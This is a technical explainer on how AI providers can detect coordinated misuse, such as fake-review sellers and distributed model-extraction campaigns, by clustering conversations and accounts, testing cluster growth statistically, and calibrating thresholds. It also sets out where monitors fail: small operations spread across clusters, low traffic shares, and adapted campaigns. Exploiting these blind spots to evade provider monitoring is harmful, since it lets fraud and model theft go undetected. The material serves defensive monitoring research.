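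Density-based algorithms find clusters where points are crowded together, and they don't need a value of k. The most common one for text is HDBSCAN, which *Are Economists Open to AI?* (2026) explains. For each point, HDBSCAN measures the radius needed to reach a set number of neighbours. It then defines the distance between two points as the largest of their actual distance and their two radii, which pushes isolated points further from everything else. It uses these distances to join all the points in the network with the smallest total distance, then keeps the groups that are most stable as the density requirement rises.

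K-means can miss small groups because larger ones take up the limited number of cluster centres. HDBSCAN avoids this problem because it doesn't use centres. *SemEnrich* (2026) ran both algorithms on sentences from radiology reports. HDBSCAN's clusters had between 5 and 1,522 sentences, while the largest of the 5,000 k-means clusters had only 296. HDBSCAN can therefore keep a small, tight group separate from a very large one, if the small group is denser than its surroundings.

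A cluster also has to meet a minimum size set by the analyst. *Unveiling Hidden Clustering* (2026), a study of radio bursts from space, set it at 100 points. With that minimum, the seller's ten conversations in a 1% sample could never form a cluster. The 100 expected in a 10% sample would form one only if the sample included at least that many and nearly all of them were grouped together. With a minimum of five, each task in the 20-task operation would have enough conversations in a little over half of 10% samples.

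Groups below the minimum size become noise or disappear into a larger cluster around them. HDBSCAN can class most of the data as noise. In *SemEnrich*, it left out 64% of the 184,535 sentences. In a test on scientific papers in *Triples and Knowledge-Infused Embeddings for Clustering and Classification of Scientific Documents* (2026), HDBSCAN found only three to five clusters and classed from 4% to 74% of the papers as noise. K-means matched the papers' true subjects much better. The study attributes this to text embeddings forming a continuous space without clear gaps. Tamkin and colleagues describe conversations with Claude in the same way. They tried HDBSCAN for building their hierarchy of clusters but preferred the method that uses Claude.

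Lowering the minimum cluster size makes the result less stable. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) ran HDBSCAN 11,760 times on texts about 12 topics, with minimum sizes from 3 to 100. The median number of clusters per topic was always at least 8 when the minimum was 15 or less, but fell as low as 3.5 with larger minimums. Anyone who reports that HDBSCAN found no suspicious cluster should therefore also report the minimum size.

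The treatment of noise matters just as much. Bhandarkar, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Thematic Patterns and User Preferences in LLM Interactions using BERTopic*, applied HDBSCAN to LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations with language models. They used about 30 topics and excluded the noise from their analysis, which is reasonable for studying common topics. *Unsupervised Document and Template Clustering using Multimodal Embeddings* (2025) assigns each noise point to a cluster according to its nearest neighbours, which would put the hotel seller back among the genuine reviews. A monitor would do better to keep the noise and cluster it again with a lower minimum. *LLM-Guided Lifecycle-Aware Clustering of Multi-Turn Customer Support Conversations* (2026) does something similar for customer-support chats and adds a step for groups that stayed unclustered.

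### Which features to compare

No algorithm can find a similarity that the features leave out. Three of the operations described so far show how differently the same features can perform:

| Feature | Hotel seller | Explicit role-play network | Moonshot's relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | same as real guests' | same as some other users' | as varied as its customers' questions |
| Prompt structure | shared if the seller uses a template | identical | varied |
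| Timing | regular if a script sends the requests | unpublished | ordinary volume per account |
| Account metadata | perhaps shared payment details | unpublished | one proxy network |

Researchers usually cluster by topic, and preparing text for this can remove evidence of coordination. Bhandarkar and colleagues deleted web addresses and emojis before clustering. They also tried deleting recurring boilerplate prompts but later dropped that step. An investigator would want to know if several unrelated accounts repeated the same unusual boilerplate or linked to the same site.

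How much of the conversation goes into the embedding also matters. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* embedded the first ten exchanges of each conversation rather than a short summary. That method would keep the names of the six hotels in the text, but they might have little effect on an embedding that also reflects everything else the user and the model wrote.

To compare prompts by structure, a provider has to separate how people ask from what they ask about. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026) did this with 7,225 conversations from WildChat, another public collection. It found six styles of asking and labelled topics separately, using 25 categories. Combining the two gives 150 groups, far too few to find a small operation. In a sample of a million conversations, the average group would contain about 6,700, and the seller's 100 conversations would make up 1.5% of a group that size.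 A shared template is much more specific than a style, so the feature has to preserve details such as the order of instructions or an unusual phrase.

Timing and metadata are most useful when the text varies. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) examined 734,173 coordinated accounts posting in Chinese within Japanese-language X. X had suspended 97% of them, and the suspended accounts were newer, shorter-lived and more rigid in their schedules than the others. Every account in the comparison was coordinated, so the result doesn't prove that these features separate coordinated accounts from ordinary users. X may also have used the same features to decide which accounts to suspend.

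Combining features can exclude people who share only one of them. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes FraudSquad, a system for finding fake reviews written by language models. It adds text embeddings to a network of reviews, so it can pick out accounts that post at the same times and write alike. A real guest might match the hotel seller's wording or schedule by chance, but fewer guests would match both. Some still would, and the more of them there are, the larger an operation must be to stand out.

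### Conversations or accounts

An analyst can also cluster accounts instead of conversations, for example by averaging the embeddings of everything an account sends. If an account's conversations scatter independently around its typical position with variance σ², the average of t conversations has variance σ²/t. Averaging all 25 conversations reduces the variance to σ²/25, so accounts that follow the same instructions should end up close together even if their individual requests look different.

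A 10% sample of conversations leaves only two or three from each of the seller's accounts, which removes most of the benefit of clustering accounts. The method therefore works best on a sample of accounts with their full histories. But a 10% sample of accounts would include only about four of the seller's, so the provider may need to process every account.

An account's average can also be misleading. A relay that forwards questions from many customers has no typical topic, and its average may lie near those of ordinary people who use the assistant for many purposes. A person who runs one fraudulent account might also use it for cooking and homework. In such cases, clustering conversations could isolate the suspicious requests, while clustering accounts would hide them.

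Clustering accounts instead of conversations also makes the seller's operation harder to detect, because its share of accounts is only a fifth of its share of conversations. Its 40 accounts could make up at most 40% of a cluster of 100 accounts, whereas its 1,000 conversations could fill ten clusters of 100 conversations.

Social media researchers often connect accounts directly, without averaging. *TeleTwin* (2026) reviews methods that connect accounts when their behaviour is unexpectedly similar, such as when they post the same links within a short time. It warns that language models make such surface signals easier to avoid. Direct connections can tie an account to an operation through a single shared feature, even if most of the account's activity is unrelated. They can also group innocent people who share that feature, so the choice of feature matters even more than in clustering.

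### What experiments show about rare topics

Recent experiments on clustering text with language models mostly measure average quality. *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, October 2026) compares its own versions of Clio and Urania with a new method that uses no embeddings. A language model writes a summary and a few keywords for each text. In a separate prompt, the model proposes topics based on the most common keywords. It then assigns each text to a topic, and the process repeats within each topic.

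That repetition could help detect small groups. The seller's six hotels each appear in about 167 of the week's 10 million conversations, too few to influence the top-level topics. Within a topic on hotel reviews, the hotels' names might be among the most common keywords, if the privacy settings allowed names. The method costs about $175 for a dataset of a million short texts, compared with $40 for Urania.

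Cohen and colleagues didn't test this possibility. In one of their tests, a judge sees six texts, five of them from the same cluster, and has to pick the one from outside it. In another, the judge matches texts to cluster descriptions. A system could do well on both tests even if it merged every group as small as the seller's into larger clusters. Their datasets with labelled intents have at most 150 categories, so the average category makes up at least 1 in 150 texts, far more than 1 in 10,000. They call new topics a weak point for fixed embeddings, but they base this on earlier work, not their own results.

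*RAILS* (2026) also lets a language model make the final assignment. It uses embeddings to find candidates among the existing labels, and the model can create a new label if none fits. Changing the embedding model altered the average score by at most about one point, while changing the language model had a much larger effect. Even a rare new kind of request could get its own label, but the scores again cover whole datasets rather than rare requests alone.

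Clio's accuracy test has the same limitation, because its 20 categories averaged almost a thousand conversations each. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that their embeddings and k-means can group "rare, outlier topics" badly, but they don't measure how often this happens. A direct test would plant groups of known sizes in real traffic and record which ones the system separates.

### Filtering before clustering

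A provider can make a rare operation less rare by removing irrelevant conversations first. If a filter keeps a share s of the operation's conversations and a share g of all others, prevalence π becomes

πs / (πs + (1 − π)g)

Suppose a model filters the week's conversations for those in which the user wants a review of a business, and it keeps 95% of the seller's conversations and 1% of the rest. The resulting sample has about 101,000 conversations, of which 950, or roughly 1 in 106, are the seller's. Those 950 could fill nine clusters of 100. A random 1% sample would be almost the same size but contain only about ten of the seller's conversations.

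Tamkin and colleagues filtered conversations before the 2024 US elections. Claude 3 Haiku answered yes or no to whether each conversation related to US politics or voting, "even if only loosely", and Clio clustered the ones that did. Many clusters were harmless, such as explanations of the political system. After seeing others, staff ran Clio again, read some conversations and removed accounts. Most of the election-related activity they removed was ordinary campaign work that Anthropic's rules prohibit, such as writing campaign material.

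After a Claude model that could operate a computer launched in October 2024, they also ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude had identified computer use. Trust and safety staff used the results to refine safeguards and act against accounts. A filter for computer use should be fairly reliable because the actions appear in the transcript. Political relevance is harder to judge. A request to make a short comment sound friendlier might belong to an influence operation without mentioning politics, and the election filter would probably drop it. The paper doesn't report how much either filter missed.

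Later stages can't recover conversations that the filter drops. If it keeps 60% of an operation's conversations, recall by conversation can't exceed 60%, however good the clustering is. The losses may also be concentrated in particular tasks. If the 20-task operation devoted only five of its tasks to reviews, the review filter would remove the other fifteen entirely.

Filtering for suspicious conversations can be worse than filtering by subject. If a classifier flags 1% of the seller's conversations and 1% of everyone else's, the seller's share of the data stays the same, and only ten of the seller's conversations remain. When an operation's requests look innocent, clustering only flagged conversations is no better than clustering a random 1% sample.

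Reading a sample of the conversations the filter rejects will reveal only its common mistakes. In the review example, the filter drops 50 of the seller's conversations along with 9.9 million others, so a reviewer who checked a thousand rejects would almost certainly see none of the seller's. An unfiltered sample gives the provider some chance of finding operations that nobody thought to filter for, but the sample would have to be closer to 10% of traffic than to 1% for an operation as small as the seller's.

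## Work out the smallest operation that stands out from ordinary users

Even if clustering puts an operation's conversations together, they stand out only if ordinary users rarely produce a similar group. The simplest sign to test for is growth in a cluster. Weekly counts are comparable only if the clusters stay the same, so the provider should fix the cluster centres and assign each new week's conversations to them instead of rerunning k-means.

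### One cluster among ten thousand

Suppose a cluster normally receives 100 conversations a week. If users act independently, the weekly count has a standard deviation of √100, or 10. A count of 120 or more would occur by chance in roughly one week in 40. That might be worth a look if it were the only cluster, but an analyst watching 10,000 such clusters would see about 250 rises that large every week even if there were no operation.

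The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a week at 5%, each of the 10,000 clusters can have only a 1 in 200,000 chance of raising one. On a normal curve, that requires a count about 4.4 standard deviations above the mean, or 44 extra conversations. (The Poisson distribution, which describes random counts more exactly, puts the figure at about 48.)

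An operation that adds 44 conversations would pass the threshold only about half the time, because the ordinary count is below 100 in about half of all weeks. It would pass 90% of the time if it added about 57.

But ordinary users don't act independently. One teacher's assignment can bring thirty similar conversations at once. If the variance is four times the mean, the standard deviation doubles to 20 and the threshold rises to 88 extra conversations. The popularity of a whole topic can also change, so the last column of the table adds a 10% weekly variation. For a cluster with a normal count of μ, the variance is then μ + (0.1μ)².

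| Normal weekly count | Extra conversations needed if variance equals the mean | If variance is four times the mean | If popularity also varies by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44 | 88 | 62 |
| 1,000 | 140 | 279 | 463 |
| 10,000 | 442 | 883 | 4,439 |

The middle row matches the average cluster in the running example. If all 1,000 of the hotel seller's conversations were in one such cluster, they would pass every threshold in that row. But a cluster of 10,000 on a topic whose popularity changes could hide four times as many.

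Using more clusters raises the Bonferroni threshold only slightly, from 3.9 standard deviations with 1,000 clusters to 4.9 with 100,000. The average cluster shrinks from 10,000 conversations to 100, and the standard deviation of its size falls from 100 conversations to 10. The smallest detectable operation therefore shrinks from about 390 extra conversations to about 50, as long as it stays in one cluster.

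The provider also has to estimate the normal count. If it compares this week with only one earlier week, both counts vary, and the threshold for a cluster of 100 rises from 44 to 62. Using an average of eight earlier weeks lowers the threshold to 47. A count test detects only changes, so if the seller was already active in those earlier weeks, the normal count includes the seller's conversations.

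### When an operation covers several clusters

If clusters average 1,000 conversations and vary only randomly, the seller's 1,000 conversations could push at most seven clusters past the threshold of 140 extra conversations. If the seller's conversations were spread evenly over 20 clusters, they would add 50 to each, or 1.6 standard deviations, and no cluster would be likely to pass the threshold.

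The seller is hard to detect because nobody knows which 20 clusters to combine. An analyst who did know would still detect the seller easily. Those 20 clusters together normally hold 20,000 conversations, with a standard deviation of 141, so another 1,000 would be a rise of about seven standard deviations.

Higher criticism is a test for this situation that checks whether more clusters are slightly high than chance would explain, without requiring any single one to be extreme. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, trace the idea to a story in the statistician John Tukey's 1976 class notes. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior researcher points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average.

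Tukey proposed measuring how far the share of significant tests exceeds the share expected by chance. Donoho and Jin repeat that comparison at every significance level α up to a chosen limit and keep the largest result. For N tests:

HC = max over α of √N × (share significant at level α − α) / √(α(1 − α))

Suppose a much larger operation adds 47 conversations to each of 200 clusters, or 9,400 in all. Each cluster rises by 1.5 standard deviations, and the chance that any of them passes the Bonferroni threshold is only about 29%. Higher criticism instead counts how many clusters exceed each of several levels. About 228 of 10,000 clusters would be at least two standard deviations above their expected size by chance, and the operation raises that to about 284. The standard deviation of this count is about 15, so the excess is 3.8 standard deviations. By Donoho and Jin's approximation, the largest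 excess across all levels passes about 3.4 in only one ordinary week in twenty, so the test would probably flag this operation.

It wouldn't help with the hotel seller, because adding 50 conversations to each of 20 clusters raises the 228 by only about six, well within chance variation.

Donoho and Jin also show where the limit lies for any test. They write the number of affected clusters as N^(1−β) and the rise in each as √(2r ln N) standard deviations. As N grows, reliable detection is possible only if r is greater than

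- β − ½, when β is between ½ and ¾
- (1 − √(1−β))², when β is between ¾ and 1

Higher criticism works everywhere above this boundary, even if the analyst doesn't know r or β in advance. With 10,000 clusters, β = ½ means 100 affected clusters and β = ¾ means ten. Between ten and 100 affected clusters, higher criticism can detect weaker signals than a test that uses only the largest rise. With fewer than ten, it has no advantage in this theory. For the seller's 20 clusters, the boundary formula requires a rise of 1.8 standard deviations in each, slightly more than the seller's 1.6.

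The boundary is only a rough guide for real data. Donoho and Jin warn that detection near it can require an enormous number of tests. In one of their examples, inside the theoretically detectable region, the expected signal was smaller than the largest value that chance would typically produce, even with ten billion tests. Higher criticism can detect that some clusters are affected even when the data are too weak to identify which ones.

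The boundary is higher for a provider that compares two weeks directly. Donoho and Kipnis (2020), in *Higher Criticism to Compare Two Large Frequency Tables*, adapt the method to large tables of counts, with disease surveillance as one application. They test whether each category's total splits between the two tables more unevenly than fair coin flips would, then combine the results with higher criticism. For categories with high counts, the required r doubles because the normal level is unknown. The seller would then need a rise of about 2.5 standard deviations in each cluster instead of 1.8. The loss is greater for very small categories, where the theory sets a minimum r only if the normal rates have to come from the other table. A provider with many small clusters therefore gains a lot from a long history.

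### The benign-coordination barrier

Both methods treat the clusters as independent, but exams can raise the counts for several school subjects at once. Ordinary users also form groups that look like operations. Khilar (2026) argues in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* that these groups determine what a monitor can detect. The October 2026 preprint is by one independent researcher and has not been peer reviewed. It covers distillation campaigns spread over many accounts that payment and network data have failed to link, leaving only their queries as evidence.

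A monitor that searches for the most coordinated group will always find one, even if every group is benign. For example, hundreds of students may ask about the same homework, or a company's scripts may send the same template from several accounts. Khilar defines the benign-coordination barrier as the score that the most distinctive benign group exceeds in only a share α of weeks, where α is the permitted false-alarm rate. The monitor detects a campaign only if the campaign's score is above the barrier.

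Suppose the hotel seller's accounts score 7, and the top benign group scores above 7 in 3% of ordinary weeks. A monitor allowed false alarms in 5% of weeks can catch the seller, but one limited to 1% can't. Khilar concedes that this definition nearly restates what a threshold is. It is still useful because a provider can measure the barrier from ordinary traffic, without an example of abuse.

If benign groups sometimes behave exactly like the operation, there is a strict limit on detection power. Let π be the probability that such a group appears in a given week. Then

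power ≤ α / π

Suppose a marketing agency writes hotel reviews in one week out of five, and its accounts behave exactly like the seller's. The monitor can't distinguish the agency's weeks from the seller's, so it must raise alarms equally often in both. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at or below 1%, it can raise alarms in at most 1% / 0.2 = 5% of the agency's weeks, so its power against the seller is also at most 5%.

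The bound assumes that the group's activity is independent of the rest of the week's traffic, and it matters only if such groups are more common than the permitted false alarms. If the agency appeared in one week out of 200, the bound would be 200% and would rule nothing out. When the bound applies, no algorithm can beat it with the same data, so the provider needs a feature that distinguishes the two groups, such as payment details. A relay like Moonshot's may match ordinary users closely enough for the bound to apply, but Khilar didn't simulate one.

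Several benign groups can also raise the barrier together. If a week contains an average of ν independent benign groups and the false-alarm rate is α, a campaign has to outscore all but a fraction of about α/ν of such groups. With 50 groups and a 1% false-alarm rate, that fraction is one in 5,000. In a simulation with 100 accounts, one tight benign group per window reduced a monitor's power from 100% to zero. However, the formula didn't fit Khilar's real data, because the threshold for the main score stayed roughly flat as the number of accounts grew.

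### How a small difference delays detection

If an operation differs from benign groups even slightly, the evidence accumulates over time. Let P₀ be the distribution of a monitor's weekly score without the operation and P₁ the distribution with it. If weeks are independent and the operation continues, the best sequential test, which updates its evidence each week, needs on average about

weeks = ln(1/α) / D(P₁‖P₀)

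Here α is the permitted chance of a false alarm over the whole test. D is the relative entropy, which measures how much evidence an average week provides that the operation is present. If scores follow a normal curve and the operation raises them by δ standard deviations, D is δ²/2. With α at 1%, a rise of one standard deviation takes about nine weeks to detect. Halving the rise quadruples the time, so a rise of half a standard deviation takes about 37 weeks.

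For the seller whose conversations are spread over 20 clusters, each cluster is 1.6 standard deviations above its baseline each week, which makes D about 1.25. Allowing for 10,000 clusters means setting α at 1 in 200,000, so the numerator is 12.2. Detecting the increase in any one of the 20 clusters would then take about ten weeks. This assumes that the seller's conversations keep falling in the same clusters and that the provider has a reliable baseline from before the operation began.

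A simpler monitor raises an alarm whenever one week's score passes a 1% threshold, but its false alarms accumulate. In Khilar's final test, a quarter of the runs without a campaign raised one within 16 weeks. A conformal test martingale keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 1%. It ranks each week against past ones, turns the rank into an evidence score, and multiplies the weekly scores together. Because each week can contribute only a limited amount of evidence, even an obvious campaign took about three weeks to trigger an alarm.

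### Khilar's experiment

Khilar tested these ideas on WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, treating each scrambled internet address as an account. The development data had about a million user messages from April 2023 to April 2024, and Khilar used the last 24 weeks for testing. After making every design choice on these data, Khilar froze the monitors and ran them once on 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024.

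Each test replaced 50 benign accounts in a week's traffic with a campaign of 50 planted accounts. Together they sent about 1,640 queries, or 33 each, which matched a typical account's volume that week. Most of the planted queries came from public training datasets, such as MetaMathQA, a collection of generated maths problems. In the final test, a detection counted only if the monitor raised an alarm with the campaign present and not in the same traffic without it.

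The monitors work on accounts instead of clusters of conversations. They embed every query and summarise each account as a set of numbers that shows where its queries concentrate. They adjust these numbers for what people asked about in the previous four weeks, so that a popular subject doesn't look suspicious in itself. Next, they compare all pairs of accounts and find the strongest pattern that several accounts share. The suspect group is the smallest set of accounts that carries half of that pattern's weight. Its score is

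score = log(coarse concentration) − log(fine concentration)

Coarse concentration measures how much the group's queries share a broad topic, and fine concentration measures how many of them are near-duplicates. A group with a shared topic but varied queries therefore scores high.

Khilar calls this basic version the two-scale test. Hollowed selection removes each account's similarity to itself before looking for the shared pattern, so one student who asks only about chemistry can't dominate the result. Multi-outlier selection examines up to 20 shared patterns and keeps the highest score.

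### Set thresholds from whole past weeks

Fixed thresholds quickly became outdated. Khilar set thresholds on early weeks to give a 1% false-alarm rate, but they raised alarms in 12% of later benign weeks. Another common method is to create artificial benign weeks by shuffling accounts or queries, but shuffling breaks up the benign coordination, such as homework groups and company scripts, that the threshold has to allow for. In a simulation with strong benign coordination, resampling accounts independently gave one test a false-alarm rate of 31% and another 100%. Resampling whole weeks kept the rate at 0.6%.

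Khilar therefore keeps each past week intact and scores it against the four weeks before it, just as the monitor would score a new week. The threshold is the score that only 1% of past results exceed. With thresholds based on the previous eight weeks, the two-scale test raised false alarms 0.7% of the time, but the other tests did so between 2.9% and 14.2%. Hollowed and multi-outlier selection used all earlier weeks instead of eight. Higher criticism, applied to individual accounts, had a false-alarm rate of 7.5% and caught at most 1% of campaigns. Khilar attributes the excess false alarms to changes in the number of accounts and in what people asked about.

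A provider could calibrate cluster counts in the same way. For each past week, it would find the weekly maximum, which is the largest rise in any of the 10,000 clusters, measured in standard deviations. It would then compare this week's maximum with the past ones. No Bonferroni correction is needed, because each maximum already covers all 10,000 clusters and reflects their tendency to rise together. With a year of history, the provider could hold the false-alarm rate to 5% by raising an alarm only when this week's maximum exceeds the second-highest of the past 52. A 1% rate needs at least 99 past weeks.

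The records will be too high if they include weeks with undetected operations. Khilar recommends keeping a frozen copy of the calibration history alongside the regularly updated one and checking how far the thresholds drift.

The barrier can also change. To measure benign coordination, Khilar compared the strongest shared pattern in real weeks with the strongest one after shuffling queries between accounts. The real pattern was 1.14 times as strong as the shuffled one in the development weeks and 2.22 times as strong in the later weeks, or 3.06 times with another embedding model. Khilar advises providers to measure this before building a monitor, and has published a script for the measurement.

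### What the monitors caught

The table gives the results for the 17 untouched weeks. Benchmarking here means a legitimate customer testing a model from several accounts on GSM8K, a standard set of school maths problems.

| | Two-scale test | Hollowed selection | Multi-outlier selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms (target 1%) | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Maths dataset campaign | 86% | 100% | 97% |
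| Benchmarking from ten accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| Benchmarking from three accounts | 88% | 34% | 93% |

In 86% to 100% of weeks, the monitors caught campaigns that sent maths dataset questions, with about 2% false alarms. They less often caught campaigns adapted to avoid detection. Comparing accounts made a large difference, since tests that judged accounts one at a time caught at most 1% of any campaign type in the development weeks.

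These results come from unusually favourable conditions. The 50 planted accounts made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in each window, whereas 50 accounts on a service with 100,000 would be 0.05%. For the hotel seller, the share would be 0.002%. The high detection rates are therefore evidence that the method works when an operation makes up a large part of the traffic examined, but not that it would find one in a provider's full traffic.

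Detection also depended on topic. In the development weeks, the two-scale test caught 93% of campaigns based on maths problems and 62% of those based on code, but only 1% of those based on Alpaca, a broad set of everyday instructions. It caught human-written maths questions at least as often as generated ones. Khilar concludes that the test detects groups that concentrate on a topic most users rarely ask about, whatever the group's purpose. Fake hotel reviews resemble many ordinary requests, so the maths results are a poor guide to how well the test would find the seller.

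The same property explains the false accusations in the table. All three monitors flagged benchmarking from ten accounts about as often as they caught distillation. The two-scale test flagged maths benchmarking in 79% to 80% of the development weeks, but a broader benchmark in only 2% to 7%. The 2% false-alarm rate applies to WildChat's users, but a company that sells model access to businesses may have many more customers who run benchmarks.

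When the two-scale test raised an alarm in the development weeks, 94% to 100% of the accounts in the flagged group were planted. But the group contained only 12% to 31% of all planted accounts, or 6 to 15 accounts in a campaign of 50. The flagged group is a reliable starting point for an investigator, but suspending only those accounts would leave most of the campaign running.

The number of weeks also limits the precision of these figures. Windows from the same week share users and events, so they aren't independent. Hollowed selection raised no false alarms in 960 windows from 24 development weeks, but if each week counts as one observation, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 12%. Repeated runs of one development experiment gave detection rates from 79% to 93%.

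The data differ from a provider's own logs in other ways. An internet address can combine several people into one account or split one person into several. WildChat contains consumer chats, not business traffic. In most tests, the monitors excluded accounts with fewer than ten queries a week. Khilar wrote down 184 predictions before running the experiments and reports that 74 failed. This makes selective reporting less likely, although the predictions have no independent timestamp.

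### What happens when the operation is a small share

Khilar found no detector that was both powerful and properly calibrated when planted accounts made up 2.5% or less of the population. To study larger populations, the experiments combined benign accounts from different weeks of the year while keeping the campaign at 50 accounts and 1,640 queries. The thresholds came from the benign data in the test itself, an advantage a working monitor wouldn't have.

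| Accounts in the population | Planted share | Caught by the two-scale test | Caught by multi-outlier selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 80% | 100% |
| 2,500 | 2% | 42% | 100% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 15% | 93% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0% | 100% |

The campaign was still distinctive in the largest population, which had 10,000 accounts. When Khilar gave the two-scale test the correct 50 accounts, their score passed the threshold at every population size. But the test examines only the strongest shared pattern, which belonged to the campaign only in the smaller populations. Among 10,000 accounts, the campaign's pattern ranked fourth, behind those of benign groups, so the test missed it. Multi-outlier selection could still find it because it examines up to 20 patterns.

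With thresholds that a provider could set in practice, the best version of multi-outlier selection was miscalibrated, raising false alarms 5% of the time instead of the intended 1% in populations of about 5,000 to 7,500. It caught between 53% and 100% of dataset campaigns. In one setting, 73% of the accounts it flagged were planted, and in another, 54% were. Detection could be harder still in real traffic, because the test populations combined accounts from different weeks, which separates users who were responding to the same homework or news.

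Khilar estimates that multi-outlier selection would flag about 160 benign accounts a week in a population of 100,000. Even if it also flagged all 50 accounts in a campaign, those 50 would make up less than a quarter of the flagged accounts.

Another approach compares all the traffic in a window with benign reference traffic, without looking for a group. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) does this with maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two sets of embedded queries. The distance shrinks in proportion to the campaign's share of the traffic, so if a campaign supplies 10% of the queries and the rest match the reference, the distance is a tenth of what it would be for the campaign alone. In Khilar's development weeks, this method caught 60% of the maths campaigns but raised false alarms 11.6% of the time.

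Filtering the accounts first would raise the operation's share, but it could also raise the barrier. Suppose 1,000 accounts asked for at least ten business reviews in a week, including all 40 of the seller's. The seller's share of this group is 4%, above the range in which every detector failed. But the other 960 would include marketing agencies and other people who write reviews in bulk. These are the benign users most like the seller, so the provider would have to measure the barrier again.

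### Starting from known accounts

Finding the rest of a campaign is much easier when some of its accounts are already known. Khilar started with 30% of the planted accounts and added the 50 accounts most similar to them. In populations of 2,500 to 10,000, this recovered 96% to 100% of the campaign. Unrelated benign groups can be left out, even if they are tightly coordinated, because the search is only for accounts that resemble the known ones. However, the experiment used thresholds unavailable in practice, and the starting accounts were all correctly identified. The campaign's size was also treated as known, whereas a real investigator would have to decide when to stop adding accounts.

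The first accounts could come from payment records, a tip from another company, or the small but reliable groups that the two-scale test flags. However, most of those groups would give a smaller start than the 30% used in this experiment.

Timing can help extend the list. Khilar's November 2026 preprint, *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, examines software that distributes one customer's requests over many accounts. Such software often makes accounts take turns, so a new request starts on one account soon after an answer ends on another. With 20% of the accounts known and 20 minutes of data, a method based on this timing ranked a campaign account above an unrelated one 92% to 100% of the time for several kinds of software. A search without known accounts failed to find groups planted in the records of a real service.

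Even a good ranking puts some wrong accounts near the top. In one test with 703 accounts, Khilar selected as many top-ranked accounts as the campaign contained, and 72% of those selected belonged to the campaign. Timing also can't establish intent. A simulated company that spread its work over ten accounts produced the same pattern as a campaign, and the method classified the two identically.

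## Measure the precision and recall of flagged clusters

A monitor's precision and recall depend on whether the evaluator counts clusters, accounts or operations. Precision by cluster is the share of flagged clusters that contain an operation. To measure precision and recall by account, the evaluator counts every account in a flagged cluster as flagged. Recall by operation is the share of operations found, and an operation counts as found here if the monitor flagged any part of it.

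Suppose a provider clusters accounts in a week when five operations are active, the hotel seller's and four others, each with 40 accounts. The monitor flags ten clusters of 100 accounts each. A later investigation establishes where the operations' accounts were:

| Operation | Accounts | Accounts in flagged clusters | Flagged clusters with at least five of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel seller | 40 | 5 | 1 |
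| Operation B | 40 | 10 | 2 |
| Operation C | 40 | 15 | 2 |
| Operation D | 40 | 30 | 3 |
| Operation E | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 60 | 8 |

If a flag is correct when the cluster contains at least five accounts from an operation, eight of the ten flags are correct and precision by cluster is 80%. The monitor found part of four of the five operations, so recall by operation is also 80%. But only 60 of the 1,000 accounts in the flagged clusters belong to an operation, so precision by account is 6%. The monitor missed the other 140 operation accounts, so recall by account is 30%.

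The counting rules affect precision and recall as much as the level of counting does. If a cluster had to consist mostly of misuse to count as bad, precision by cluster would fall from 80% to zero. If finding an operation meant flagging at least half of its accounts, recall by operation would fall to 20%.

Counting an operation as detected when any of its accounts is flagged also favours monitors that flag many accounts. A monitor that flagged 1% of accounts at random would find part of a 40-account operation 33% of the time and part of a 500-account operation 99% of the time. Monitors should therefore be compared with random flagging at the same rate. In the example, 1,000 accounts drawn at random from 2 million would include 0.1 operation accounts on average. The monitor found 60, so it is far better than chance even though its precision by account is only 6%.

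Researchers studying coordinated social media accounts have proposed scores that combine these levels. In *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025) calculate the F1 score for each cluster, which is 2PR / (P + R) for precision P and recall R, and report the highest. This penalises methods that split an operation over many clusters, which an analyst would have to piece together. But an analyst without labels wouldn't know which cluster had the highest score.

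They also propose a weighted precision. If cluster k has n_k accounts and a share p_k of them belong to an operation,

weighted precision = Σ n_k p_k² / Σ n_k p_k

Since n_k p_k is the number of operation accounts in cluster k, weighted precision is the purity of the clusters that contain those accounts, averaged over the accounts. If 30 of the seller's 40 accounts were in a cluster of 100 and the other ten had a cluster to themselves, weighted precision would be 47.5%. Accounts alone in a cluster count as zero in both sums, so a method could score 100% by pairing two of the seller's accounts and isolating the other 38. The score is therefore informative only alongside recall.

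### Label flagged clusters by hand

Nobody knows the totals in that table for real traffic, so people have to label the flagged clusters. Reviewers need four labels: operation, benign coordination, unrelated users and undecided. If they label 20 of 50 flagged clusters as operations, 20 as benign coordination or unrelated users, and 10 as undecided, precision by cluster is between 40% and 60%. Dropping the undecided clusters would give a single figure of 50% and hide that uncertainty.

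Reviewers who know that a monitor flagged a cluster may be more likely to see abuse in it. An evaluator can reduce this bias by mixing in clusters that the monitor did not flag and hiding both the flags and the machine-written labels. Two people should label some of the same clusters independently. If they often disagree, the definition of an operation is probably too vague.

To estimate precision by account, reviewers can examine a random sample of accounts from each cluster. If 5 of 20 belong to an operation, the estimate is 25%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 49%.

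A reviewer who reads only a few conversations may not recognise an operation. Suppose the hotel seller's 1,000 conversations are in a cluster of 5,000. A reviewer who reads ten at random will see two of the seller's on average, and those two will concern the same hotel only one time in six. Counting hotel names across the whole cluster would be a much better test.

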